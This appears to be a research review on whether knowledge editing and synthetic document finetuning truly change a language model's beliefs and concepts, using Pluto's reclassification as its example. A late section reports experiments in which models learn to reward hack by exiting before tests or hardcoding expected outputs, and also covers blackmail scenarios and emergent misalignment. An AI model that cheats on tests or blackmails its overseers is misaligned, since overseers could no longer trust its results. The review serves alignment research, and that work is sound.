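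The implanted true statements were included to control for this problem, since they came from the same kind of documents. Without them, the probes caught more of the false events from before the cutoff, so SDF does leave traces unrelated to truth. The hypothetical features are more troubling, because representing a statement as a "what if" is close to not believing it. For egregious statements, the probe results match the models' behavior, since models gave up these statements most often when challenged. That match is better evidence of shallow belief than separability is. A probe's failure, however, shows only that no linear classifier of this kind found a difference in one layer of one small model.

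### Gravity as an inverse cube law

Newton's law makes the force between two bodies proportional to the inverse square of the distance between them. One of the egregious statements replaces the square with a cube:

$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}\quad\text{becomes}\quad F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^3}.$$

Under an inverse cube law of gravity, doubling the distance would divide the force by eight instead of four. Such a law conflicts with much of what the model learned about astronomy. Even a slight disturbance would send a planet spiraling into the Sun or away from it.

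After the edit, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it said the law was false.

This is hard to describe on the usual picture of belief. A physics student can knowingly use a wrong formula in an exercise, but would treat it as an exercise. The edited model used the formula as if it were correct. The edit seems to have changed which information the model uses to solve a problem, while leaving the older information available when a request mentions errors. Similarly, people whose old theories of the natural world slow them down on a science test retain both the old and new theories, although they usually answer using the newer one.

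*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that whether a model's belief varies with context depends mostly on the belief's content, and much less on whether it came from finetuning or ordinary training. If so, some inconsistency is normal for a language model, and tests of an implanted belief need a control. A tester could give the model the same pairs of requests, one to solve a problem and one to criticize a text, about facts that nobody edited.

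An edit can succeed in only some contexts, and for a narrow purpose this may be enough. An engineer who needs a model to write school worksheets with eight planets may not care how it reviews an astronomy article. A general claim that the model's concept has changed requires success across contexts, because sorting Pluto correctly in a quiz and spotting the error in "Pluto is the ninth planet" should draw on the same concept. The tester should report results for each kind of request separately, because an average would hide a failure in one of them. A model that is right in every quiz and wrong in every critique averages 50%, the same as one that is right half the time in both.

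### Beliefs that don't come up

Other researchers have had more trouble than Slocum and colleagues did getting models to use what SDF taught them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, needed models to hold beliefs about who prefers which coding style, for example that users like explicit loops. In early experiments, the models reliably gave the implanted answer to direct questions, but the belief "often failed to surface" when they wrote code. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, call this a saliency problem and report that others have run into it too.

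Højmark and colleagues traced part of the problem to two features of the recipe that keep the model from mentioning cakes at random. The tag at the start of each document teaches the model to bring up the statement mainly after the tag, and the ordinary web pages dilute it further. Removing both helped, but models still seldom recalled the implanted information in some of the coding environments. Making a belief easier to retrieve when it is relevant also seems to make it more likely to come up when it isn't.

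The way Slocum and colleagues scored practical tasks may explain some of the difference. They instructed their judge to mark generic answers as ambiguous, and they left ambiguous answers out of the results. A model that wrote an ordinary program without touching on the implanted statement would therefore usually not have counted as a failure. The tasks also contained strong hints. The task for the Fibonacci statement, for example, included the claim that traders cluster their orders around certain percentage levels, which is close to the statement itself.

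For the planet edit, a comparable task would be to plan a scale model of the Solar System for a school corridor, from a prompt that mentions neither Pluto nor definitions. The tester should report the share of plans that follow the new definition, the share that follow the old one and the share that avoid the issue. If nearly all the plans avoid the issue, the test has not shown that the language model uses either concept.

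### Beliefs switched on by a prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of statements. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false statements, putting the relevant statement in the marked part before each document. Then they tested the model on statements not in the training data, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. One question was how many meters above sea level Canada's capital is.

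An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the statement and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 statements and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the trained model came close to models trained with SDF on the specific statement, except for events after the training cutoff. It was clearly weaker than those models when a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted the statement.

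The requirement not to mention the prompt substantially lowers these figures. In a smaller experiment with 40 training statements, the original model followed 30% of the new statements, but only 8% without naming the source. The requirement makes sense if the goal is for a model to treat the statement as its own knowledge. It would be a poor requirement for a definition, because someone who says "by the IAU's definition, no" may have fully adopted that definition.

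Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to penalize the model for mentioning the prompt. The scores rose, but they warn that the new scores are harder to trust, since the model may have learned only to avoid mentioning the prompt. They also translated the activations in the model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms came up often when the original model processed a false statement, but hardly at all in the trained models. This supports the behavioral results but is not conclusive, because a model could represent falsity in some other form.

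Models that had gone through ordinary SDF on a single statement also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the prompt-conditioned model kept most of this ability. An engineer who uses SDF to install a definition should therefore check whether the model still identifies Hogwarts as fictional, as well as whether it can still name the discoverer of Pluto.

### From beliefs to a definition

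None of the 24 statements redefines a word. Slocum and colleagues say they studied isolated factual beliefs, and they list larger systems of connected beliefs and normative beliefs as untested. A revised concept resembles both, because it connects to many other beliefs and its definition is partly a rule about how to use a word. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* gives a hint about normative views. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from the training topics, although the shift still influenced a separate task about gender bias. If definitions behave like this, a model might apply the new rule to familiar planets but return to the old one for unfamiliar bodies.

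The effect of plausibility is harder to apply to the planet edit, because the edit contains two different kinds of statement. "Astronomers voted in 2006 to define a planet by three conditions" reports an event. For a model trained only on earlier text, this statement would be in the easiest class to implant, because nothing in its training contradicts it. "Pluto is not a planet" contradicts many textbooks. SDF might implant the first statement very deeply and hardly affect the second. The model would then firmly believe that astronomers had adopted a definition, and defend that belief in debate, but still count nine planets.

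A tester who used the belief-depth tests unchanged could easily overlook how the model sorts things, because the tests' judge looks for signs that the model accepts the implanted account. A plan for a museum exhibit that described the vote in Prague and then listed Pluto as a planet would contain many such signs. The tasks are still useful if the judge looks only at how the model sorts things.

### Whether giving way shows a missing concept

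Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to argument as part of belief depth. This is reasonable up to a point for beliefs, because a claim that a model drops at the first objection probably had little influence on its reasoning. But Burge's patient gives up his view about arthritis as soon as the doctor corrects him, and on Burge's account he had the concept all along. Quine would add that no statement is immune to revision, even one that began as a definition. A model that kept the IAU's conditions for being a planet whatever anyone told it would be unlike an astronomer, who would revise them given good reason.

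What matters is which challenges the model resists. For the planet edit, a tester could write down the appropriate reactions in advance:

| Challenge | Appropriate reaction |
|---|---|
| "Are you sure? Everyone knows Pluto is a planet." | Keep the classification |
| "But Pluto is round and orbits the Sun." | Agree, and point to the third condition |
| A credible report that Pluto has cleared its orbit | Keep the definition and reclassify Pluto |
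| The text of a later IAU resolution with new conditions | Change the definition |

The third row is especially useful because a model that has only learned to defend "Pluto is not a planet" would reject or ignore the report.

The existing results suggest that SDF models would do well on the first row and less well on later ones. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out conflicts between an implanted statement and other facts, the models often replied vaguely about the need for "a nuanced understanding" and kept the statement. They abandoned it much more readily when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. This may not show respect for good evidence, because the unedited model abandoned the truth about as readily when the search returned the false account, apparently in response to how authoritative the text looked.

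The training was also insensitive to the quality of evidence. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every generated document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The original model easily recognized such documents as untrustworthy when asked about them. But when it was trained on them, the notice weakened its belief in the egregious statements and had little or no effect on its belief in the others. A person who came to believe something this way and then defended it against every objection would seem more indoctrinated than knowledgeable.

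Some of this may be how language models hold all their beliefs, including the true ones. A fair test would challenge the unedited model in the same way on a definition it learned in ordinary training, such as that of "mammal". It would then compare how sensibly the unedited model defends that definition with how sensibly the edited model defends its definition of "planet".

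## What an edit changes inside the network

Two edited models could give the same answers to every question about planets and still reach them in very different ways. Philosophers disagree about whether such a difference could mean that one model has the concept of a planet and the other lacks it.

### The same answers from different processes

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written down every conversation of that length in which one side's replies all make sense, a number that is enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats the search each time the person replies. Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought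 of everything it says. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block's argument is about intelligence in general, but it is easy to adapt to a single concept. A table could, in principle, list the correct classification for every possible description of a celestial body up to a thousand words long. A system that only looked up answers in this table would correctly classify 2017 OF201 and any body a tester could invent, without comparing them with the IAU's conditions. If Block is right, the system would not have the concept of a planet.

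Others think that having a concept is just behaving correctly across a wide enough range of cases. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who wrote that a robot that behaves in all the ways essential to a speaker knows the language as much as a person does, whatever its mechanism. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. If so, Block's example gives us no reason to look inside. Block had considered one fault in the machine's behavior, that it could not discuss news from after its responses were recorded, and answered that someone can be intelligent without following current events.

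Nobody could build either the machine or the table. Block estimates the number of conversations at roughly $10^{1500}$, more than the number of particles in the universe, but his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. A real model can't store a verdict for every description, so correct verdicts on many new cases are good evidence that it follows some general rule. But a test covers only a tiny sample of cases, and many different rules would give the same verdicts on that sample. Knowing the mechanism helps predict the model's answers to untested cases, so even someone who agrees with Dummett has a reason to study it.

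Block's argument about intelligence rules out only certain kinds of mental process, so Martians could think quite differently from people and still be intelligent. This suggests a modest aim for anyone examining an edited model, which is to look for a mechanism that would count against a change of concept, such as a patch that blocks the old answer but leaves the old rule in place.

### One mask for many edits

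In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked whether editing a model with ROME or MEMIT overwrites the old fact or only suppresses it. In their example, an edit makes a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium".

They used a binary mask, a grid $K$ of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited weight matrix $\hat{W}$. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written $\hat{W}\odot K$, keeps the weights where the mask has a one and sets the rest to zero. If each edit depended on different weights, a mask that reversed one edit would not reverse the others, so they trained a single mask on many edits at once.

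For ROME, they used 3,000 edits to ten kinds of fact. The training program loaded the edited matrix for each edit, applied the shared mask and adjusted only the mask, by minimizing

$$\beta L_{\text{KL}}+\max(0,\,L_{\text{sparsity}}-S_{\max})+\max(0,\,L_{\text{restoration}}+\delta).$$

$L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the masked model's predictions are from those of the original model. $L_{\text{sparsity}}$ is the share of weights that the mask removes, and the second term penalizes any share above $S_{\max}$, which was 10%. The last term uses

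$$L_{\text{restoration}}=-\big[\log P(o\mid x)-\log P(o^*\mid x)\big],$$

where $o$ is the original answer to the prompt $x$ and $o^*$ is the new one. It penalizes the mask until the original answer is more probable than the new one by a set margin $\delta$. Finally, they applied the mask to edits that they had not used in training:

| Method and model | Weights removed from the edited layer | Original answer more probable than the new one | Same top answer as before the edit |
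|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The ROME mask also worked on ten kinds of fact that were not used to train it, reversing 77% of the edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

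Holmov and colleagues measured how much each module added to the answer's score to see what the mask removed. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward module that ROME had edited added about 35 times as much to the new answer's score as it had to the old answer's score before the edit. Attention modules in later layers then amplified this signal, while the later feed-forward modules changed little. The mask removed most of the extra attention. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT work by drawing excess attention to the new answer, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

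Running ROME with the mask already in place reduced the share of successful edits from 98% to 38%. The paper describes the masked weights as necessary for editing, which is a little too strong, since more than a third of the edits succeeded without them.

The old facts clearly survived, because a mask trained on other facts contains no information about what Marie Curie discovered. This is less surprising once we look at the arithmetic of an edit. As Liu and colleagues write it, a locate-and-edit method replaces a matrix $W$ with

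$$\hat{W}=W+\Delta.$$

ROME adds $\Delta$ to the old matrix and leaves every other layer unchanged, so anything that cancels the effect of $\Delta$ should bring back the old answer. Holmov and colleagues could also reverse over 90% of edits by removing the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most. More surprisingly, they found that one small mask reverses many unrelated edits, mostly at positions where the edits had made only small changes.

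The attention explanation fits GPT-2 XL best. After ROME edits, that model gave the new answer an average probability of 87%, while the original model had given the old answer 4.5%. In LLaMA-3.2, the corresponding figures were 0.02% and 0.0025%, so the new answer was more probable than the old one had been but still very unlikely.

These experiments edited facts, not definitions, and used two editing methods on models with at most seven billion weights. They do not show that synthetic document finetuning also leaves the old information intact. An obvious next step is to apply such a mask to the ROME edits in ConceptEdit, which changed about a third of the model's judgments about instances. If the old definition and the old judgments came back together, the same mechanism probably supported both changes.

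### Stored or still in use

A model may no longer use a concept that researchers can still recover from it. A word processor can restore yesterday's draft from its undo history, but that draft doesn't affect what the program prints today.

Block distinguishes a system's dispositions, which are what it would do in response to different inputs, from its capacities, which also include what it would do if its internal state were different. An intelligent person who is paralyzed keeps the capacity to reply sensibly but has lost the disposition. Similarly, an edited model may keep the capacity to answer "radium" even if no ordinary prompt produces that answer. The mask changes the model's internal state, so it can reveal a capacity, but it can't show that the old fact affects the edited model's normal answers.

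An edited model can usually keep the ability to apply the old rule without this being a problem, just as scientists can keep traces of a childhood intuition. The edit has failed only if the model still uses the old rule on questions where it should use the new one.

There is some evidence that an edited model can retain its old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied edited models that pass the usual tests but return to the old answer when certain text comes before the question. They call this superficial editing. The added text doesn't alter the weights, so the edited model is still disposed to give the old answer in some contexts.

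In one setting, models edited with AlphaEdit returned to the old answer more than 70% of the time. Xie and colleagues had kept only test items on which some edited model had already reverted, so this figure does not estimate how often edits fail in general. But they had selected those items using other methods (ROME, MEMIT and MEND), so the result suggests that different editing methods share many of the same weak points.

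Xie and colleagues traced the reversals partly to particular attention heads. In later layers, some of these heads carried information about the old answer to the position from which the model predicts the next word. In a Llama 3 model edited with ROME, switching off the most prominent heads lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36%, but raised that of the new answer only from 16% to 21%.

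This result is compatible with Holmov and colleagues' finding. In both, attention in later layers carries information to the final prediction, and the context may determine whether the old or the new information is stronger. A planet edit that worked this way would be fragile, since a passage about Tombaugh's discovery could be enough to make the model say again that there are nine planets.

### Removing the old information

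An engineer worried about such reversals might try to delete the old information instead of suppressing it. Researchers tried something similar before large language models existed, using word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. To reduce gender bias, they found a direction that separated words such as "he" and "she" and removed that component from the vectors of words such as "nurse". In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that such methods removed the bias by one measure but left it largely recoverable. Words that had leaned toward one gender still lay close to each other, and a classifier could learn to tell the two groups apart.

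Later researchers defined more exactly what removing a concept should achieve. In this literature, a "concept" is any property that people can label, such as gender or part of speech, which is much less than a way of sorting things into a kind and reasoning about them. *LEACE* (2023) uses a standard called linear guardedness. Let $X$ be a model's activations and $Z$ the labels, such as "planet" and "not a planet". A linear classifier predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function, such as log loss, the usual training loss.

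*LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every label:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Many changes to the activations would make the averages equal. The LEACE method uses the one that moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it in a form that, in the simplest case, comes to

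$$r(x)=x-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu).$$

$\mu$ is the average activation, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ picks out the direction associated with the label, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ restores the original scale. The formula then subtracts the result.

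Suppose that a model represents each of four bodies with only two numbers:

| Body | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Planet | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | Planet | (3, 4) | (2, 4) |
| C | Not a planet | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| D | Not a planet | (1, 3) | (2, 3) |

Before the change, the planets average (3, 2) and the other bodies average (1, 2), so a classifier can sort them perfectly by the first number. The overall average is (2, 2) and the two numbers are uncorrelated, so the formula replaces each first number with 2. Both groups now average (2, 2). A linear classifier trained with log loss can do no better than give every body a 50% chance of being a planet.

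However, the information is still there. The second number differs from 2 by 2 for both planets and by 1 for the other bodies, so a nonlinear rule can separate them perfectly. Even the linear rule "the second number is above 3.5" classifies three of the four bodies correctly. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about convex losses, not the number of correct answers. A language model's own layers are nonlinear, so they might be able to use information that counts as removed under the formal standard.

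Information removed from a model's activations can still influence a classifier retrained on them. *LEACE* removed gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and tested how well a classifier could still predict people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the changed activations brought the gap back up to 0.158. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such problems by showing that a later linear classifier with more than two categories can leak a two-valued property that linear classifiers cannot predict directly.

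He and colleagues point out two further limits. The guarantee covers the data used to compute the formula and doesn't automatically extend to new data. A property that is undetectable overall can also remain detectable within subgroups. After they removed information about chest tubes from X-ray representations, a classifier could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

They prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the property to remove is correlated with one that should stay. In the planet example, the old category is correlated with being at least as wide as Mercury, though some moons are wider than Mercury and Pluto is narrower. If an engineer removes the old category but keeps any linear information about whether a body is at least that wide, the category will remain partly readable among the wide bodies, the narrow ones or both.

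Removal also fits the planet edit badly because the old and new concepts share eight members. Deleting the whole distinction between planets and other bodies would damage the new concept as well, so the engineer would have to delete only what separates the old rule from the new one. Pluto is the only one of the nine old planets that the new rule excludes, so this would require many descriptions of invented bodies that count as planets under only one of the rules.

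### What a probe can establish

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a property. If a probe could identify which invented bodies had cleared their orbits, we would know that the model had at least extracted the information needed to apply the IAU's third condition. But the probe would not show that the model uses this information to classify bodies as planets.

A probe that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) explains that linear probes and linear removal both rely on the hypothesis that networks represent properties as directions in their activations. There is good evidence that this holds for some properties, but much less that it holds for all of them. A probe may also fail because its labels use different categories from the network's. Researchers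 at first needed nonlinear probes to read the board state from a network trained on the board game Othello. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A probe for "planet" could likewise fail if the model classifies astronomical bodies differently.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. They argue that researchers should not rely on any one condition alone. The table puts the conditions in simple terms and applies them to the planet edit.

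| Condition | Rough meaning | After the planet edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation tends to match what is true | It separates true from false statements about which bodies meet the IAU's conditions |
| Coherence | Representations of related statements fit together | If "Pluto is a planet" reads as true, "Pluto has cleared its orbit" does too |
| Uniformity | The same representation works across different subjects | A probe trained on statements about asteroids also works for invented bodies |
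| Use | The model's outputs depend on the representation | Changing the representation changes the model's verdict |

Probes test the accuracy condition most directly. They can also check coherence and uniformity, but use requires a different kind of evidence. The truth probes that Slocum and colleagues used had some uniformity, but a persuasive prompt was enough to reverse their results.

The four conditions are also about beliefs, so a model could meet them all for "Pluto is not a planet" without having a new rule for which bodies count as planets. To apply the conditions to a concept, a tester would have to check them across many cases that the old and new rules classify differently.

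### Changing the activations to test for use

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information inside the network and seeing what happens to the output. *LEACE* removed linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models and then measured how well the models predicted text. In the smallest LLaMA model, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left the error at 0.69. The model therefore depends on this information, or on something that the method removed along with it.

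The size of the effect of removing information about parts of speech depends on the method. An older technique raised the error to 3.24, probably because it did more damage to other information. Researchers using only that technique would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

The layer where a probe is most accurate can differ from the layer where an intervention has the largest effect. In BERT, probes for parts of speech work best in fairly early layers, but removing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time had its largest effect at layer 11, near the end. An engineer who chose where to edit a concept by looking for the most accurate probe could therefore choose a layer where changing the information makes little difference.

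For the planet edit, a tester could write two descriptions of an invented body that differ only in whether it has cleared its orbit, run the model on both, and copy the activations for that detail from one run into the other. If the model uses the IAU's third condition, which requires a cleared orbit, this should change both whether the model calls the body a planet and how many planets it counts in the invented system. Copying the activations for an irrelevant detail, such as the body's color, should change neither. If the label changed but the count didn't, the new rule would be controlling the model's use of the word "planet" but not its reasoning about how many there are.

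A similar test could show whether the old concept is still active. Suppose an edited model still sometimes counts nine planets, but switching off a few attention heads makes it count eight without harming its other answers. Then the old information was probably causing the mistake. If switching off the heads changed nothing, the result would be less informative. Holmov and colleagues note that, in earlier research, later layers could compensate when part of a network was disabled, so a component can matter in normal use even if the model gives the same answer without it.

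## How an edit shapes what the model learns next

A concept affects what someone learns next as well as what they say now. A student who hears that Mars and Jupiter go around the Sun in the same direction will expect the same of Saturn more readily than of a comet, because the student groups Saturn with the other two. An edit that changed a model's concept of a planet should therefore change what the model learns from later examples, even if those examples never define the word.

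In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that examples alone can't determine how to generalize from them. He invented the word "grue" for green things observed before a certain time $t$ and blue things not observed before $t$. Every emerald examined before $t$ is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalizations imply different colors for the first emerald dug up after $t$. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that people can reasonably extend them to new cases. He thought "green" was projectible because people had so often relied on it before.

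A tester could use the same kind of ambiguity on an edited model. Suppose an invented catalogue gives Mars, Jupiter and Neptune the code K, and the Moon and Halley's Comet the code L. After fine-tuning the model on these entries, the tester asks it for Pluto's code. The entries fit both the old rule for planets and the IAU's, but a model using the old rule would likely answer K, and one using the IAU's would likely answer L. The word "planet" never appears, so the model can't answer by reciting the definition. The tester would also need entries that rule out simpler patterns such as size, and an unedited copy of the model trained on the same entries for comparison.

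### Documents in favor of cheating

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested an implanted belief about reward hacking by examining how it affected what the model learned next. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a flawed test without doing the task. A model that learns to do this in reinforcement learning, where a program rewards it for high-scoring answers, can also start behaving badly in unrelated situations, such as by cooperating with malicious users. This is an example of emergent misalignment, where narrow training produces broadly harmful behavior.

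One countermeasure is inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began the training examples with a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without that instruction. The usual explanation is that the instruction accounts for the bad behavior, so training does less to turn the model into an assistant that behaves badly without being asked. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in training recent Claude models.

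Jose and Stastny tested whether implanting a belief beforehand could replace the prompt. They used SDF to train Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. One document was a magazine article dated 2035 about how the technology industry had come to value reward hacking. The edited model favored this view more than the original model did on all eleven belief tests, most of which came from Slocum and colleagues. It kept to the view more firmly under hostile questioning and was more approving of actual examples of cheating.

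The reinforcement learning used 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases, so an honest solution would usually fail. The prompt described two ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests run, and writing the expected outputs directly into the code. Jose and Stastny measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor. The other two came from scenarios where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

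Models that learned to cheat without having seen the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five training runs. Those trained on the documents first scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. The $p$-value of 0.008 is the smallest that a comparison of so few runs can give, because there are only 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{9}{4}}=\frac{1}{126}\approx 0.008$$

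An inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that the cheating is allowed, worked much better than the documents. Models trained with this prompt also learned to cheat, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

Part of the difference between the two groups existed before any reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the blackmail score from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons that Jose and Stastny can't fully explain. Leaving that score out gives a fairer picture of what the model learned from cheating:

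| Misalignment without the blackmail score | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Model trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

When the model trained on the documents went through the same reinforcement learning with the flaws repaired, it reached only 0.334, so most of its increase came from learning to cheat. That increase was four times as large as the original model's. If the model had come to treat cheating as harmless, the increase should have been smaller.

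### Adding an association and overriding one

Jose and Stastny also checked whether documents could steer this kind of learning at all. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which AI systems that cheat on tests also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. After the same reinforcement learning, the model gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical choices much more often than before. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect without the other.

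They conclude that SDF, at this scale, can add an association but can't easily override an existing one. Llama had no strong prior link between cheating and consequentialism, so the documents could create one. It probably did link cheating with being a bad AI system, because people often write about reward hacking as a danger. The documents changed what the model said about cheating but apparently left that link in place.

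The planet edit involves both kinds of change. "2017 OF201 is not a planet" gives the model a classification it lacked, while "Pluto is not a planet" overrides one it has met many times. If the distinction holds for definitions, an edited model might extend later lessons correctly to newly discovered bodies and incorrectly to Pluto. But the documents changed what was supposed to follow from reward hacking, not its definition. That is closer to revising part of the concept's inferential role than to changing which actions count as reward hacking.

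The positive control also differed from the main experiment in its aim, which was to produce a trait rather than prevent one, and in the size and subject of its document set. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the control doesn't show which difference mattered.

The documents may also have presented one behavior as acceptable while the model learned another. In the magazine article, good AI systems find loopholes "and tell us about them". A sample question from the belief tests also describes a system that reports a loophole to its developers. During reinforcement learning, the model earned reward for exploiting the loophole, whether or not it reported it. A model that fully accepted the article's view could still regard unreported cheating as wrong. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better.

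Another possibility, which they favor, is that the documents strengthened the association instead of weakening it as intended. An article arguing that reward hacking is not a sign of misalignment still mentions the two together many times. The edits that Qin and colleagues studied linked DiCaprio to Syria even in sentences that denied the connection, so a similar effect here would not be surprising.

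The comparison with the prompt is also not purely a comparison of two ways to implant a belief, because the prompt was present during training and absent from the tests. The model could therefore learn to misbehave only when it saw that prompt, while the documents gave it no such signal for keeping the cheating separate. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, warn that researchers can misread such results if they don't control for the difference between training and test prompts.

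The experiment used one model, one set of programming problems and LoRA, which trains relatively few weights. Its two hundred million tokens are a lot for SDF but very few compared with the trillions that may be used in a model's original training. More documents, or training all the weights, might override the old association. The result still shows that a model can do better on every belief test and yet learn the opposite of what the belief would suggest.

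### Training examples that fit two rules

Other researchers have studied the same question under the name of midtraining, training on documents after a model's original training and before developers turn it into an assistant. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came closest to Goodman's problem in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained models on documents about one of two methods, following a charter of fairness rules or choosing the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments consistent with both methods.

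When the two rules later conflicted, the models usually followed the one they had read about. GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, followed the charter in 90% of cases after reading about the charter and chose the cheapest crew in 92% after reading about profit. The documents had determined how the model generalized from ambiguous examples, which is what a concept should do.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that clearly favored the other rule. The model that had read about the charter now followed it in only 13% of cases, and the one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew in 46%. They take this as a sign that midtraining is fragile, but a careful reasoner might also have changed its mind. In terms of probability, what the model should conclude from examples $d_1,d_2,\dots$ depends on

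$$\frac{P(\text{charter}\mid d_1,d_2,\dots)}{P(\text{profit}\mid d_1,d_2,\dots)}=\frac{P(\text{charter})}{P(\text{profit})}\prod_i\frac{P(d_i\mid\text{charter})}{P(d_i\mid\text{profit})}.$$

An assignment that both rules predict equally well contributes a factor of 1. All the evidence about which rule to follow therefore came from the 164 clear assignments, and none came from the 8,028 ambiguous ones.

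More worryingly, the model's answers after the change still showed knowledge of the charter's rules and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before. A tester who only talked to the model would have missed the reversal.

The models were also poor at applying rules they had only read about. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples required only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter beforehand raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of the other two from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues found something similar with "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, such as ending each line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning on code that used four of the rules made the models less likely to use the other four.

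The Python 4 result may be the most relevant to definitions, because the eight rules together define a language. If an engineer later trained the edited model on examples that can be classified using only an object's shape and whether it orbits the Sun, the model might gradually stop applying the IAU's third condition, even if it could still recite that condition.

### Midtraining studies that disagree

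Jose and Stastny report a more encouraging result from Li and colleagues, who linked unrelated traits in documents, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Training a model to show one trait then brought out the other. This fits the idea that adding an association is the easier task.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to change an association that the training data already contained. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and added documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, at about 1% of the text. The share of questions on which the model chose the bad action fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had generated no documents. The benefit lasted through later training as an assistant, so added documents can have a lasting effect despite the existing text if there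 are enough of them and the model is trained on them early enough.

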